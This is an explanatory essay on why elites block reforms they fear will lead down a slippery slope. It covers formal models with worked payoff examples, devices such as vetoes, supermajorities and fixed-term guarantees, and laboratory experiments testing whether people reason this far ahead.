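*Political Economy in a Changing World* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2015) extends the theory to shocks that people expect but whose timing they can't predict. Its main example, loosely based on Russia before 1917, has three groups, the tsar, the moderates and the Bolsheviks, and five states that differ in who is shut out of politics. The states range from one where the tsar represses both other groups to a Bolshevik dictatorship. In the middle state, nobody is repressed and the moderates make the decisions. Repression does every group some harm, but in any year a shock may give the Bolsheviks the chance to take over, and this is more likely in states where the left has more freedom.

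If the Bolsheviks could never take over, the moderates would keep the middle state, where they set policy without having to repress anyone. The danger of a takeover can lead them to start repressing the left. But the tsar may be more willing to share power with the moderates when the Bolsheviks are stronger. He fears that if he shares power, the moderates will go on to ally with the Bolsheviks against him. The stronger the Bolsheviks are, the more dangerous that alliance is for the moderates, so he can expect them to stay in the middle state. In the four-state chain, the middle class likewise kept the constitution because it feared the workers.

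A frightening extreme doesn't always make moderate reform safe. In an earlier draft, *Political Economy in a Changing World*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2013) also described an opposing force. If sharing power gives extremists more opportunities to seize it, the tsar has a reason to refuse beyond the slide itself. Which force is stronger depends on the payoffs and on how much each concession raises the chance of a takeover.

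Expectations about repression are also self-reinforcing. If the Bolsheviks could easily repress their opponents once in power, those opponents have more reason to repress them first. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that small differences in how difficult repression was might therefore explain why Russia repressed first its left and then its right, while Britain did much less of either. This explanation doesn't require Russia to have had a "culture of repression".

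The timing of a threat matters too. Suppose a country has settled at a moderately democratic constitution, and a new threat then changes payoffs or power only in states more democratic than that one. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that the country will not go back, because nobody with the power to return it to a less democratic state wanted to before the threat appeared, and the threat has not made those states more attractive. The country may even move further towards democracy. If the same threat had arrived earlier, the country might never have reached this constitution.

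Two countries with the same institutions and interests can end up with very different institutions because a shock reached one of them a few years earlier. *Nobel Lecture* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives a simple account of why institutions persist or change, in which small existing differences can have large effects during periods of disruption. Acemoglu suggests parallels between European colonisation, the spread of industrial technology in the nineteenth century, and current decisions about developing and using AI.

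### Reforms that nobody has tried

The elite in the three-state example knows exactly what a constitution would bring. The 2015 paper also includes a model in which the people in power don't know how well a reform will work or whether they will still be able to reverse it.

An example with invented payoffs shows how this affects their choice. Everyone gets 10 a year from the quality of the present arrangement. The reform's quality is equally likely to be high or low, and averages 12. The reform brings a new group to power, which sets policy to its own taste, so the incumbents get 1 less than the reform's quality. The newcomers would likewise get only 9 if the old arrangement returned. The incumbents therefore want to keep the reform only if its quality is above 11, while the newcomers want to keep it if its quality is above 9.

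Suppose one reform's quality will be 14 or 10, and a riskier one's will be 18 or 6. If the first turns out badly, the incumbents get 9 and want to go back, but the newcomers get 10 and will block them if they can. If the second turns out badly, the newcomers get 6 and want to go back as well, so the mistake lasts only one period. If the incumbents are very patient and have some chance of learning a reform's quality without trying it, perhaps by watching a neighbouring country, they will try the riskier reform and hold off on the safer one. They would gain on average from the safer reform even if they could never undo it, but they lose little by waiting, and waiting keeps them from getting stuck with a bad reform.

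Acemoglu and colleagues proved more generally that, among reforms with the same average result, very patient incumbents try those whose possible results lie close together or very far apart, but not those in between. They have little to lose when the spread is small, and when it is large, the newcomers would also want to undo a failure. Their refusal of the reforms in between is less firm than the ruler's. They go ahead if the neighbour's experience turns out well, and they would try the safer reform at once if they could learn only by trying.

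### Trust

In the three-state example, the payoffs determine what the middle class will do, so the elite can make only one correct forecast. With other payoffs, two different forecasts can each be correct, and the same institutions can lead to either refusal or reform. Just two changes to the example of the ruler and the merchants, again with invented payoffs, produce such a case.

First, suppose the middle class gets 3 a year in democracy instead of 7, so that it likes the constitution, worth 4, best. If it alone decided what came after the constitution, it would keep the constitution, and the elite would reform. Second, suppose a coin toss decides each year which of the two groups has more power under the constitution and can replace it. The elite can restore absolutism, and the middle class can bring in democracy. Both groups have a β of 0.9.

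If each group expects the other to leave the constitution alone, both leave it alone. The elite then gets 8 every year and the middle class gets 4, and neither can do better. The elite reforms because it foresees this outcome.

If each expects the other to strike at the first opportunity, the sums change. Leaving the constitution in place for one more year gives the elite 8 and then an even chance of absolutism or democracy for ever, a weighted average of

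0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × (6 + 2)/2 = 4.4 a year.

That is less than the 6 it can secure by restoring absolutism at once. For the middle class, the average is

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (1 + 3)/2 = 2.2 a year,

which is less than the 3 it can secure by bringing in democracy. So each group does strike when it can, and each was right to expect it of the other. The elite foresees this as well, and never grants the constitution.

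The institutions and payoffs are the same in both outcomes. Both groups prefer the constitution to every other arrangement, but they may still fail to get it. The distrust can't sustain itself when β is below ½, because another year of the constitution is then worth the risk. It would also disappear if the elite could no longer restore absolutism, since the middle class would have no restoration to prevent. An elite that insisted on keeping this power might therefore create the danger it wanted to guard against.

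### Expecting to change places

People may also accept a transfer of power if they expect to belong to the group that gains it. The idea that social mobility supports democracy goes back at least to Alexis de Tocqueville in the 1830s. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin examined this idea formally in *Social Mobility and Stability of Democracy* (2017) and found that mobility can also undermine democracy.

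In their first example, 40 per cent of people are rich, 20 per cent are middle class and 40 per cent are poor. Policy is a number, and the three groups' favourites are 1, 0 and −1. Each person loses the square of the distance between the policy and her favourite. There are two periods, and the rich hold power in the first. If everyone stays in the same class, the rich keep power and choose 1 again. If instead everyone is reshuffled at random between the periods, a rich person faces a 40 per cent chance of being rich, 20 per cent of being middle class and 40 per cent of being poor. Her expected loss from a policy p is then

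0.4(p − 1)² + 0.2p² + 0.4(p + 1)² = p² + 0.8,

which is smallest when p is 0, the policy that the middle class would choose. So she hands power to the middle class, which contains the median voter.

Mobility can overcome the fear of a slide in the same way. In the original three-state example, with a β of 0.9, suppose that each member of the elite has a chance q of dropping into the middle class after the first year, and that nobody changes class after that. Reform gives each member 2 more in the first year. In each later year, a member expects 2 + 5q with reform and 6 − 5q without it. Later years have a total weight of 9, so the elite reforms if 2 + 9(10q − 4) is positive, which requires a q above about 38 per cent. The elite still knows that democracy will follow, but its members are now likely enough to end up in the middle class, which gains from democracy.

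Mobility in one direction can also make people abandon an arrangement that would otherwise last. Suppose the middle class governs, and more than half of its members will trade places with rich people before the second period. On average, its members will then want a policy closer to 1 than to 0, so they hand power to the rich and democracy ends. Acemoglu and colleagues found that when everyone can eventually reach every class, faster mobility makes democracy more stable if the median voter's preferences are close to the average for the whole population, and less stable otherwise.

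With a longer future, people can disagree with their own later selves. In an example with infinitely many periods and a β of 0.8, between a quarter and a half of the middle class moves up each period. A middle-class voter wants her class to govern next period and the rich to govern later, when she will probably be rich. She wants to hand over power now if she expects democracy to last, but would rather wait if she expects the next middle class to hand it over. No fixed plan fits both preferences, so in equilibrium the middle class hands over power with some probability each period. Even an outsider who knew everyone's interests perfectly couldn't predict when democracy would end.

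| Changed assumption | Effect on blocking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected shocks occur | They wear away states that last only through fear of a slide | Roberts |
| Steps can be tiny, and each new decision-maker resembles the last | The slide happens anyway, and patience only slows it | Gieczewski |
| Refusal risks a crisis that reform would prevent | The elite reforms above a threshold (14.5% a year at a β of 0.9) | Extension of the three-state example |
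| The poor can threaten revolt only occasionally | The elite shifts power because its promises of money are not believable | Acemoglu and Robinson |
| Radicals might seize power | Can strengthen or weaken it | Acemoglu and colleagues, 2015 paper |
| Nobody knows how well the reform will work | Very patient incumbents hold off on moderately risky reforms and try very risky ones | Acemoglu and colleagues, 2015 paper |
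| Two forecasts can each fulfil themselves | Depends on whether the groups trust each other | Extension of the three-state example |
| Decision-makers expect to change class | Weakens it if they expect to join the group that gains power | Acemoglu and colleagues, social mobility paper, and extension of the three-state example |

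## Ways to make the first step safe, in theory

Shocks, tiny steps and crises can all end blocking without anyone planning it. A reformer who doesn't want to wait for them can redesign the first reform so that the people who fear the slide will accept it. In the three-state example, the reformer has to raise the elite's payoff from 6 a period to 8 without exposing it to the 2 it would get in democracy. The calculations below keep those invented payoffs and, in most cases, a β of 0.9.

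### Reforms that leave power where it is

The easiest way to avoid a slide is to leave anything that would shift power out of the first step. Suppose the ruler keeps full control but sets up honest courts for disputes between merchants. Trade grows a little, and the elite now gets 7 a period and the middle class gets 2. The elite adopts this reform at once, because nobody else gains the power to take it further.

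The reasoning holds well beyond this example. Suppose one person decides both before and after a reform that she likes. She will leave the new arrangement only for a stable one that she likes even more, so the reform can't lead her anywhere worse than where she began. In the general theory of Acemoglu and colleagues, the rationality axiom then rules out her keeping the original arrangement. A slide can hurt her only if someone else makes the later decisions.

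A group that votes is less safe, because different members can pass each change. Suppose four voters need three votes to change anything, and there are three policies, x, y and z. From best to worst, two voters rank them z, y, x, the third ranks them y, x, z, and the fourth ranks them x, z, y. Three voters would support a move from x to y, and three would then support a move from y to z. The third voter likes y best, but she votes to stay at x because moving to y would lead to z, her least favourite. She does this even though moving to y would not change anyone's voting power. The problem arises because the fourth voter prefers both x and z to the middle option, y. Volokh calls such preferences "multi-peaked" and traces a class of slippery slopes to them.

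A reform can also make the next measure cheaper without affecting votes. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, Volokh suggests checking what information, tools, experience and legal powers a measure would give the government. For instance, street cameras bought to deter muggers make it cheaper to add face recognition later. A first step is about as safe as it can be if it doesn't make later measures cheaper and leaves the same people in charge.

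Such reforms are often weak, however. Merchants invest under the constitution because the ruler can no longer confiscate their property. If he keeps all his power and only promises not to confiscate, the merchants have no more reason to trust his promise than he had to trust theirs, so the courts in the example bring the elite only part of the gain.

They can also make a larger reform harder to get. An elite that already receives 7 gains only 1 from the constitution instead of 2, and it would lose more from democracy than before. It now accepts the constitution only if β is below (8 − 7)/(8 − 2), or 1/6, instead of 1/3. The middle class gets 2 instead of 1, but it is less likely ever to get 4.

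### Vetoes and supermajorities

If the elite keeps a veto over later constitutional changes, the middle class can no longer bring in democracy alone. The constitution is then stable, and the elite accepts it at any β. A veto is less threatening than the power to restore absolutism because it only lets the elite block changes. In the earlier coin-toss example, the power to restore absolutism could make both groups strike first.

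A supermajority rule can have the same effect. If the elite holds 30 of the 100 seats in parliament and an amendment needs 71 votes, the other 70 members can't pass it without at least one elite vote.

How high such a requirement has to be depends on what the voters want, as *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson 2000, published 2004) shows. In the model, voters choose a quota, the number of votes needed to replace the status quo. They don't yet know what the proposals will be, but each knows how likely she is to favour change. Voters who are more likely to favour change prefer a lower quota. Barberà and Jackson call a quota *self-stable* if the voters who would prefer a different one are too few to change it under the rules in force, which may set a separate, higher quota for changing the quota itself.

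A natural combination of rules, a simple majority for ordinary business and two-thirds for amendments, can fail to protect majority rule. In an example from Barberà and Jackson, 11 of 16 voters each have a 99 per cent chance of favouring any given change, and the other 5 each have a 1 per cent chance. Majority rule requires nine votes, but the 11 would rather require six. Any six supporters will almost certainly come from their group, so each of the 11 is more likely than not to be among them. The 11 make up more than two-thirds of the voters, so they can amend the rule. The two-thirds requirement protects majority rule only if at least a third of the voters don't want a lower quota and at least a third don't want a higher one.

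Barberà and Jackson proved that majority rule is safe in every society if changing it requires unanimity. Under their assumptions, majority rule gives voters the highest total expected payoff. Any other quota that helps some voters must therefore hurt someone else, who will block the change.

Using one quota for everything is riskier, since some societies then have no self-stable quota at all. In another of their examples, three of five voters want a quota of 2, one wants 3 and one wants 4. If the quota is 3, the first three can lower it to 2. Two votes are then enough to change it again, so the other two can raise it back to 3. Acemoglu and colleagues set aside cycles like this one in their general theory, but a badly chosen amendment rule can produce them.

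California shows how a high voting requirement can fail. Until 2000, school bonds there needed two-thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. Proposition 39 passed with 53.4 per cent of the vote and lowered the requirement to 55 per cent. The two-thirds rule had therefore protected the minority only until a simple majority voted to change it. One article of the European Union's draft constitution avoided this mistake by letting national leaders give up unanimity in an area only by a unanimous decision.

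Barberà and Jackson also hold the set of voters fixed, whereas a slide usually works by changing it. Suppose a simple majority can add seats to the parliament in which the elite holds 30 out of 100. If the majority adds 20 seats and fills them with its own supporters, the elite's opponents will have 90 votes out of 120, or 75 per cent, enough to pass an amendment that requires 71 per cent. A lock on amendments therefore has to cover membership too, which is why bargains such as the Missouri Compromise and Lebanon's National Pact dealt directly with the balance of seats or offices.

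In their 2020 essay, Acemoglu and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a new majority may simply ignore the guarantee. In the models, the decision-maker is whoever can actually change the arrangement, regardless of the constitution. If the middle class controls the treasury and the army, it can still move to democracy despite a written veto.

The guarantee holds only if the middle class would lose more by breaking it than it would gain. With a β of 0.9, the extra 3 a period in democracy is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30 in total. The penalty would have to be severe, since 30 is more than four periods of the middle class's income even under democracy. Foreign lenders might impose it by calling in loans, or an army loyal to the elite might impose it by resisting. But an army that can defend the veto may also be able to restore absolutism, in which case the mutual distrust returns.

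### A right that rules out the feared end point

Volokh proposes using a constitutional right to limit how far regulation can go. As he explains in The Volokh Conspiracy, a constitutional right to own guns would prohibit total bans and make confiscation much less likely. Some voters who oppose registration only because they fear confiscation could then support it, or at least oppose it less, which would make modest controls easier to pass. The right could benefit both people who want moderate protection for gun owners and people who want moderate restrictions on them.

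Voters have to trust the courts for this to work. In June 2008, the US Supreme Court ruled out a general ban on guns in *District of Columbia v. Heller*. The following month, the gun-control advocate Dennis Henigan argued in Cato Unbound's *Does Heller Point the Way to Victory for Reasonable Gun Laws?* (2008) that the slippery-slope case against background checks, licensing and registration had lost much of its force. David Kopel, who opposes gun control, agreed in Cato Unbound's *slope still slippery* (2008) that the immediate risk had fallen, but he doubted that the protection would outlast a president who appointed judges with a different view of the Second Amendment. Volokh, in the introduction to his series on The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that *Heller* was a 5–4 decision and might be overruled.

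Henigan and Kopel both applied Volokh's reasoning but disagreed about how long the guarantee would last. Arguing over how many people own guns or how well registration works could not have settled that disagreement.

Recognising a right can also start a slippery slope. Volokh warns that it may change the attitudes of judges and voters, who then extend the right until it overturns the modest regulation it was supposed to make possible. In 2022 the Supreme Court relied on the Second Amendment to strike down New York's rule that people must show a special need before carrying a handgun in public. Supporters of modest gun control who had accepted a right to own guns in exchange for registration would therefore have had reason to worry that the right would expand. The bargain holds only if both sides believe the courts will keep the right's scope roughly unchanged.

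### Delaying the slide, or making it less likely

A ceiling doesn't have to last forever, because people discount the future. Suppose the constitution is certain to last T periods, after which the middle class brings in democracy. The elite's average payoff per period, weighted by β as before, is

(1 − βᵀ)w(c) + βᵀw(d).

It accepts if this is at least w(a), which rearranges to

βᵀ ≤ (w(c) − w(a)) / (w(c) − w(d)) = 1/3.

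If β is 0.9, βᵀ is about 0.35 after ten periods and 0.31 after eleven, so a credible ban on further change has to last 11 periods. The middle class then gets 4 in each of those periods and 7 in each later one, far more than under absolutism.

Instead of postponing the slide, a reformer could make it less likely. Let q be the probability that the constitution gives way to democracy at the end of any given period, if it has lasted that long. Let R be the total value of reform to the elite. It receives w(c) in the first period, and after that it either faces the same prospects again or gets democracy for good:

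R = w(c) + β[(1 − q)R + q·w(d)/(1 − β)].

Refusing is worth w(a)/(1 − β). Requiring R to be at least that much and solving for q gives

q ≤ (1 − β)(w(c) − w(a)) / (β(w(a) − w(d))) = (0.1 × 2)/(0.9 × 4) ≈ 0.056.

The elite accepts the constitution if the risk of a slide is no more than about 5.6 per cent a period. In the earlier calculation, where the slide came either in the next period or never, an elite with the same β would have accepted a risk of up to 37 per cent, because it had to run that risk only once.

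| Elite's β | Periods the constitution must last if its end is certain | Highest acceptable risk of a slide per period | Average life of the constitution at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 50% | 2 periods |
| 0.80 | 5 | 12.5% | 8 periods |
| 0.90 | 11 | 5.6% | 18 periods |
| 0.95 | 22 | 2.6% | 38 periods |
| 0.99 | 110 | 0.5% | 198 periods |

With a discount factor (β) of 0.9, a constitution that could fall at any time has to last 18 periods on average to make the first step safe for the elite, while one with a fixed end needs to last only 11. A constitution that could fall at any time may fall early, when this harms the elite most, and the chance that it falls very late doesn't make up for that. Fixed terms are therefore a more efficient way to reassure people than vague claims that further change is unlikely.

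The two methods also work together. If the constitution were certain to last six periods and only then became vulnerable, the elite would accept a risk of about 14 per cent a period from then on.

Both remedies become impractical when the elite is very patient. A bar of 11 years is imaginable, but hardly anyone could believe that one would last 110 years, and most political systems can't keep the risk as low as half a per cent a year. The remedies work best when people are patient enough to fear the slide but not so patient that they care about what happens several generations from now.

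How long the bar lasts also depends on who can repeal it. If the middle class can repeal it by an ordinary vote, it lasts only as long as the middle class wants it to. Some delays are harder to repeal because they are practical. A country with no register of voters needs time to compile one, and a chamber whose members serve long, staggered terms changes hands slowly whatever the voters want.

A second chamber can also reduce the risk in each period. If two chambers each had an independent 23 per cent chance of approving democracy in a given period, the chance of both approving would be about 5 per cent, just low enough to satisfy an elite with a β of 0.9. But if the same voters elected both chambers on the same day, the second would rarely disagree with the first and would add little protection.

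The elite would also have trouble checking any estimate of the risk, because watching a neighbouring country's constitution survive for ten years would barely help it distinguish a risk it would accept from one it would not. A constitution with a yearly risk of 5.6 per cent, which the elite would accept, has a 56 per cent chance of lasting that long. With a yearly risk of 10 per cent, which the elite would not accept, the chance is still 35 per cent.

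### Paying the people who lose

Compensating the elite seems the most direct remedy, but in the example the middle class is too poor to pay in advance, and a promise to pay later has the same commitment problem as a promise to stop at the constitution. At a β of 0.9, the elite would consent in return for about 3.8 in every period of democracy, if it could count on being paid.

If a court or a foreign guarantor could enforce the payments, the middle class would probably never have to make them. After paying 3.8 a period, it would keep only 3.2 in democracy, less than the 4 it gets under the constitution. It would therefore stay with the constitution, and the elite would receive its 8 a period without any transfer. Any enforceable payment above 3 a period has this effect. Such a payment acts as a fine for moving from the constitution to democracy, and a reformer who can find someone to enforce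 it needs no other guarantee.

Compensation can be expensive even when the payer is willing. *The virtues of gradualism and legitimacy in the transition*, by Dewatripont and Roland, describes a government in Eastern Europe that needs workers' approval to lay many of them off and make industry more productive. Only the workers know what other opportunities they have, so the government risks paying some of them more than they would need to leave. The government does best to reform gradually if it can't commit itself to future policy and exit payments would strain the budget so much that a partial reform is better than a full one.

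### One package or many steps

Much of the work on gradual reform comes from the debate over how formerly communist countries should have moved to markets. One camp favoured a "big bang", with most reforms at once, and the other favoured a sequence of smaller steps. *The Design of Reform Packages Under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1993; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1995) found that a gradual programme may be easier to start when nobody knows how well the reforms will turn out.

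An example with invented numbers shows why. Two measures together are equally likely to bring voters a gain of 10 or a loss of 15. If voters adopt both at once and the result is bad, they can undo them and lose 12 instead of 15. The average result is (10 − 12)/2 = −1, so they refuse. Now suppose they can try one measure first. They lose 2 during the trial but learn whether the pair will work. If it will, they adopt the second measure and end up with 8. If it won't, they undo the first, lose another 4, and end up with −6. The average is now +1, so they agree to the trial.

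A trial works only if the same voters still decide what happens afterward. Suppose the first measure empowers a group that will continue whatever the result. If the result is bad, the original voters then lose 17 instead of 6. Their average payoff falls to −4.5, so they are better off refusing the trial. A sunset clause, under which a reform lapses unless renewed, has the same weakness. It reassures the ruler only if the people the reform empowers can't renew it themselves.

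Dewatripont and Roland also advise governments to order reforms so that each one creates a constituency for the next. This is good advice for a government that wants to complete the programme, but someone who likes the first reform and fears the last could fairly call the same sequence a slippery slope. The ruler objects to the constitution for this reason, since it creates a constituency for democracy.

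An earlier paper, Dewatripont and Roland (1992), gives people more reason to be suspicious of a reformer's first offer. In its model, a government can use the threat of later proposals to win a majority for a programme that harms majority interests over time. A group that expects to be in the minority tomorrow accepts concessions today, and its votes help the government squeeze another group. People who know that a reformer can do this will consider what may follow the first offer, however generous it is.

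*The role of political constraints in transition strategies* (1994) explains that supporters of big-bang and gradual reform both wanted changes that would be hard to reverse. Big-bang supporters hoped to move so fast that a later government would be stuck with the result, while gradualists hoped to build support along the way. A fast package therefore suits a reformer who has a brief chance to act and expects opponents to take over soon, while a gradual one suits a reformer who needs the consent of people who are still unsure. *Gradualism versus Big Bang* simulates economic growth under the two approaches and finds that even a fairly small expected chance of reversal is enough to make policymakers prefer gradualism. According to Iwasaki and Suzuki's *Radicalism versus Gradualism* (2014), the debate was still running about 25 years after the transition began.

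The 2020 essay by Acemoglu and colleagues supports the opposite approach to Dewatripont and Roland's, because it shows that arrangements last longer if they preclude small changes. The four-state chain illustrates how this works. In that chain, the elite agrees to the constitution because the middle class fears the workers and so will go no further.

The elite's choice changes if Parliament can also raise taxes on it a little without letting the workers in. This modest step would give both groups 5 a period and leave the middle class in charge. The middle class would take it and stop there, since going on to democracy would still end badly for it. The elite would then get 8 once and 5 in every later period, an average of 5.3, so it would refuse the constitution and keep its 6. If the constitution could be replaced completely but not partially amended, the modest step would be unavailable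 and the elite would agree again. Both groups would gain from ruling out the step in advance, although the middle class would later regret having done so.

Whether small steps help therefore depends on what people fear. If voters doubt a reform will work, and they will still be in charge when the results arrive, they should want small steps they can undo. If they already like the reform but fear what its new supporters will do next, a settlement that can't change a little at a time is more reassuring. People with both worries might accept a trial that doesn't shift power, followed by a fixed settlement if the trial goes well.

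### The cost to later reforms

Most of these devices reassure the blocker by making further change harder, and some of that change may turn out to be necessary. A unanimity rule lets one member hold up a reform that everyone else needs. An 11-period bar stays in force even if the country finds in the third period that its constitution can't cope with a famine or a war. Barberà and Jackson note that most real constitutions leave room for amendment, although nothing in their model explains why a society would want it.

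An emergency clause restores some flexibility, but if the middle class could use an emergency to bring in democracy, the chance of that counts towards the 5.6 per cent risk per period that the elite is willing to bear. Even with no other route to democracy, the elite would accept the clause only if it expected such a use less than once every 18 periods on average.

A narrower guarantee does less damage, because the elite doesn't need the constitution to stay exactly as it is. With a β of 0.9, it agrees to the first reform as long as its payoff in later periods never falls below about 5.8, since 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 5.8 is just over 6. The guarantee could therefore prohibit only the later changes that would take the elite below that level. But the drafters would have to judge which reforms would do so before anyone had tried them, and the reforms a country comes to need most urgently may be ones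 nobody had thought of when it wrote the guarantee.

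## Laboratory games and surveys: do people look that far ahead?

The ruler in the three-state example works out who will hold power after a reform and what those people will do with it, then turns down an immediate gain because of that forecast. The theorems assume that people can do this. Experimenters can test the assumption because they set the payoffs and know what each subject stands to gain or lose.

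No published experiment appears to have had people play the three-state game for money or vote repeatedly on who may vote next. Several have tested parts of the reasoning, and one comes fairly close.

### Refusing an offer before power shifts

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley had pairs of students divide a resource worth 1 point a round. Player A proposed a split, and player B could accept it or fight. If B fought, each player lost 0.2 points, and the winner of a lottery got the whole resource for that round and all later ones. B had a 70 per cent chance of winning in the first round but only 30 per cent from the second round on. If B accepted the first offer, A would be much stronger when they next bargained, and A could not commit to staying generous.

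After each round, the computer continued the game with a fixed probability. This probability works like a discount factor (β), because a round that may never happen counts for less. Tingley set it at 0.7 for half of the 72 students and 0.3 for the other half.

With a discount factor of 0.7, owning the resource from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.33 points. Fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 2.13 to B. If B waits, A only has to match what B could get by fighting later, which is 0.3 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 0.8, or 0.56 after discounting. Accepting even the entire resource in the first round would therefore be worth only 1 + 0.56 = 1.56 to B, so B should refuse every first offer. With a discount factor of 0.3, by the same calculation, B should accept any first offer above 0.73.

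Tingley focused on the second half of each session, when every student had faced 11 opponents. B refused 63 per cent of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 per cent when it wasn't (one-tailed p = 0.08). The gap was wider for offers of at least half the resource (61 versus 45 per cent).

The students' choices shifted in the direction the theory predicts, but by much less. Many refusals in the shorter games were sensible, since A offered only 0.63 on average. The acceptances in the longer games are harder to explain with the model, because in 37 per cent of cases B took an offer that a far-sighted player who didn't mind risk would have refused. Some of these students may have disliked the lottery.

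McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, also found, with a different model, that subjects chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. In many earlier experiments, where players could cheat or cooperate and neither side was gaining strength, a longer future made people more cooperative.

Tingley's game still differs from the ruler's problem. The ruler can refuse and keep things as they are, but for B, refusing means fighting. The game therefore tests whether people act on a coming loss of power, but not whether they would give up a reform they like to prevent that loss.

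### Refusing a good package in the hope of something better

*Reciprocity and Resistance to Comprehensive Reform* (Fischbacher and Schudy, 2010) describes an experiment in which people also turned down a good reform because of what they expected to happen next, but out of hope rather than fear. Committees of three voted on a package of three bills. Each bill gave one member 6 points and took 2 points from each of the others, so the whole package gave everyone 2. Any member could veto the package, in which case the committee voted on the bills one at a time by majority.

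Vetoing the package should gain a member nothing, because each bill hurts two of the three members, and selfish members who can't make binding deals would reject all three bills. But the package failed 64 per cent of the time when members could see one another's later votes, and 48 per cent of the time when those votes were secret.

Open ballots mattered because members could see who had supported their bill and repay the favour. The member whose bill came first had the best position, since the other two might support it in the hope of getting her vote later. She vetoed the package in 47 per cent of cases with open ballots and 25 per cent with secret ones. With open ballots, vetoing earned her about 7.5 points on average, compared with 6 from the package, even though only a quarter of members whose own bill had passed then voted for a later bill that cost them money.

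These vetoes differ from slippery-slope blocking, in which the ruler refuses because he fears what accepting will lead to. The members refused because of what they hoped would follow. Both kinds of refusal still require looking past the first vote, and members got better at this with practice. Over 12 rounds with open ballots, the veto rate of members whose bill came first rose from about 20 to about 70 per cent.

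### Holding on to power, and giving it away

Battaglini and Mechtenberg (2015), in *When Do Conflicting Parties Share Political Power?*, studied a privileged group that could share its power. They put 324 subjects into groups of six, each with some "yellow" and some "blue" players. The yellows, who were in the majority nine times out of ten, chose the rule for an election that would give each player of the winning colour 5 extra points. They could choose majority rule, which would let the larger colour win, or a rule under which the computer picked one player at random and that player's vote decided the election. Under the second rule, each colour's chance of winning equalled its share of the group.

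Yellow players chose the shared rule only 12 per cent of the time. In two other versions, a blue player could pay 1 point to take 7 from every yellow, either after the election or before it, by ending the game. The share then rose to 27 and 29 per cent. Blue players often carried out this threat, although rational players, as usually defined, would not, because punishing cost them money and gained them nothing.

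The refusals don't count as slippery-slope blocking either. If everyone votes for their own colour, a yellow player earns 4.5 extra points on average under majority rule and about 3.2 under the shared rule. The yellows would therefore refuse to share even if they were guaranteed that nothing further would change, like the contented ruler who earns more under absolutism.

One result does resemble something a fearful ruler might worry about. When the yellows won the election, blue players punished them 46 per cent of the time under the shared rule and 34 per cent under majority rule. The shared rule made the blues more likely to win, and Battaglini and Mechtenberg suggest that it also led them to expect a better result, which made them angrier when they lost. Once actual punishments are counted, yellows who chose the shared rule did worse on average than those who kept majority rule.

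Voters can also be too willing to transfer power. *Can political gridlock undermine checks and balances?* (Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra, 2020) reports an experiment in Uruguay in which 243 subjects decided whether an executive should need the legislature's agreement. If a subject removed that check, the executive could pass any reform it had proposed, but in most versions the subject lost 24 points, which represented corruption. Subjects knew only how likely a reform was to help them. In some cases they also knew that the executive or the legislature was unbiased, meaning that it always backed the policy that was better for voters.

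| Situation | Average gain from removing the check (when it costs 24 points) | Estimated share who removed it |
|---|---|---|
| No gridlock | −24 | 10% |
| Gridlock over a reform that is 90% likely to help | +40 | 41% |
| Gridlock, with an unbiased executive proposing the reform | +56 | 59% |
| Gridlock over a reform that is 20% likely to help | −72 | 29% |
| Gridlock, with an unbiased legislature opposing the reform | −104 | 20% |

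Subjects used the information, since they removed the check most often when doing so was most valuable. But gridlock made them more willing to remove it even when the reform would probably hurt them. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain this, because they answered almost 88 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly on the first attempt. The design may have slightly encouraged this behaviour, because every scenario included a question about whether there was gridlock.

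Forteza and colleagues assumed that the executive would do exactly what it had announced, so participants had no reason to fear that it would use its new freedom to pass something else. The experiment does show that some people hand over power even when the screen in front of them shows that they will lose by it. That makes it less likely that ordinary voters routinely reject good reforms because of a loss they would have to work out for themselves. Forteza and colleagues point to Peru in 1992, where 71 per cent of people polled supported President Alberto Fujimori's closure of the legislature.

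### Promises that held without a guarantee

Whether people in a laboratory would break a promise like the merchants' depends partly on how they treat the past. Under its Markov restriction, the general theory assumes that people ignore the past when they make plans.

Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2016), in *Persistence of Power*, tested that restriction with 156 students in committees of three. Each committee divided a budget of 200 tokens, with a 70 per cent chance of another budget after each one. One member, the agenda setter, proposed the division, and at least two of the three had to approve it. In one version, a setter whose budget passed kept the position automatically. In another, the committee voted separately on whether to keep her.

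Setters kept their position from one budget to the next more than 94 per cent of the time in both versions. With the separate vote, 92 per cent of committees kept the same setter for four budgets in a row. If members had ignored history, including the setter's past generosity, they would always have removed her in that vote, since each of the others would have had a one in three chance of replacing her.

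Members rewarded setters who had treated them well. They also tended to leave a setter out of later coalitions if the setter's proposal had failed. Agranov and colleagues proved that such behaviour can be rational if players remember only who last departed from what the others expected.

This has little bearing on a ruler who gives up all his power. It matters more for a reform that leaves him with something the merchants need every year, such as his votes for the budget, because the merchants might then keep a promise that the basic model predicts they will break. But the committees were tiny, and members could chat before each proposal. Agranov and colleagues also cite several experiments, including some on legislative bargaining, in which theories that ignore history predicted behaviour well.

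Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, varied how far people could trust a promise. They put 160 students in Argentina into pairs, each with a "ruler" who could tax and a "citizen" who decided how hard to work. The ruler could promise a low tax, or give up the power to tax in return for a promised payment. The computer made these promises binding with a probability that differed between versions of the game.

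More binding promises led to better results overall, even when the ruler had to give up power to benefit from them. But only large improvements had a significant effect, although in theory even raising the chance that the ruler's tax promise would bind from zero to 25 per cent should have increased the pair's total payoff from 1 to 1.875 points. The students also cooperated more than predicted when promises were worthless, and less than predicted when they were reliable. A weak guarantee may therefore persuade fewer people than the calculations for the three-state example suggest, while some people will cooperate with no guarantee at all.

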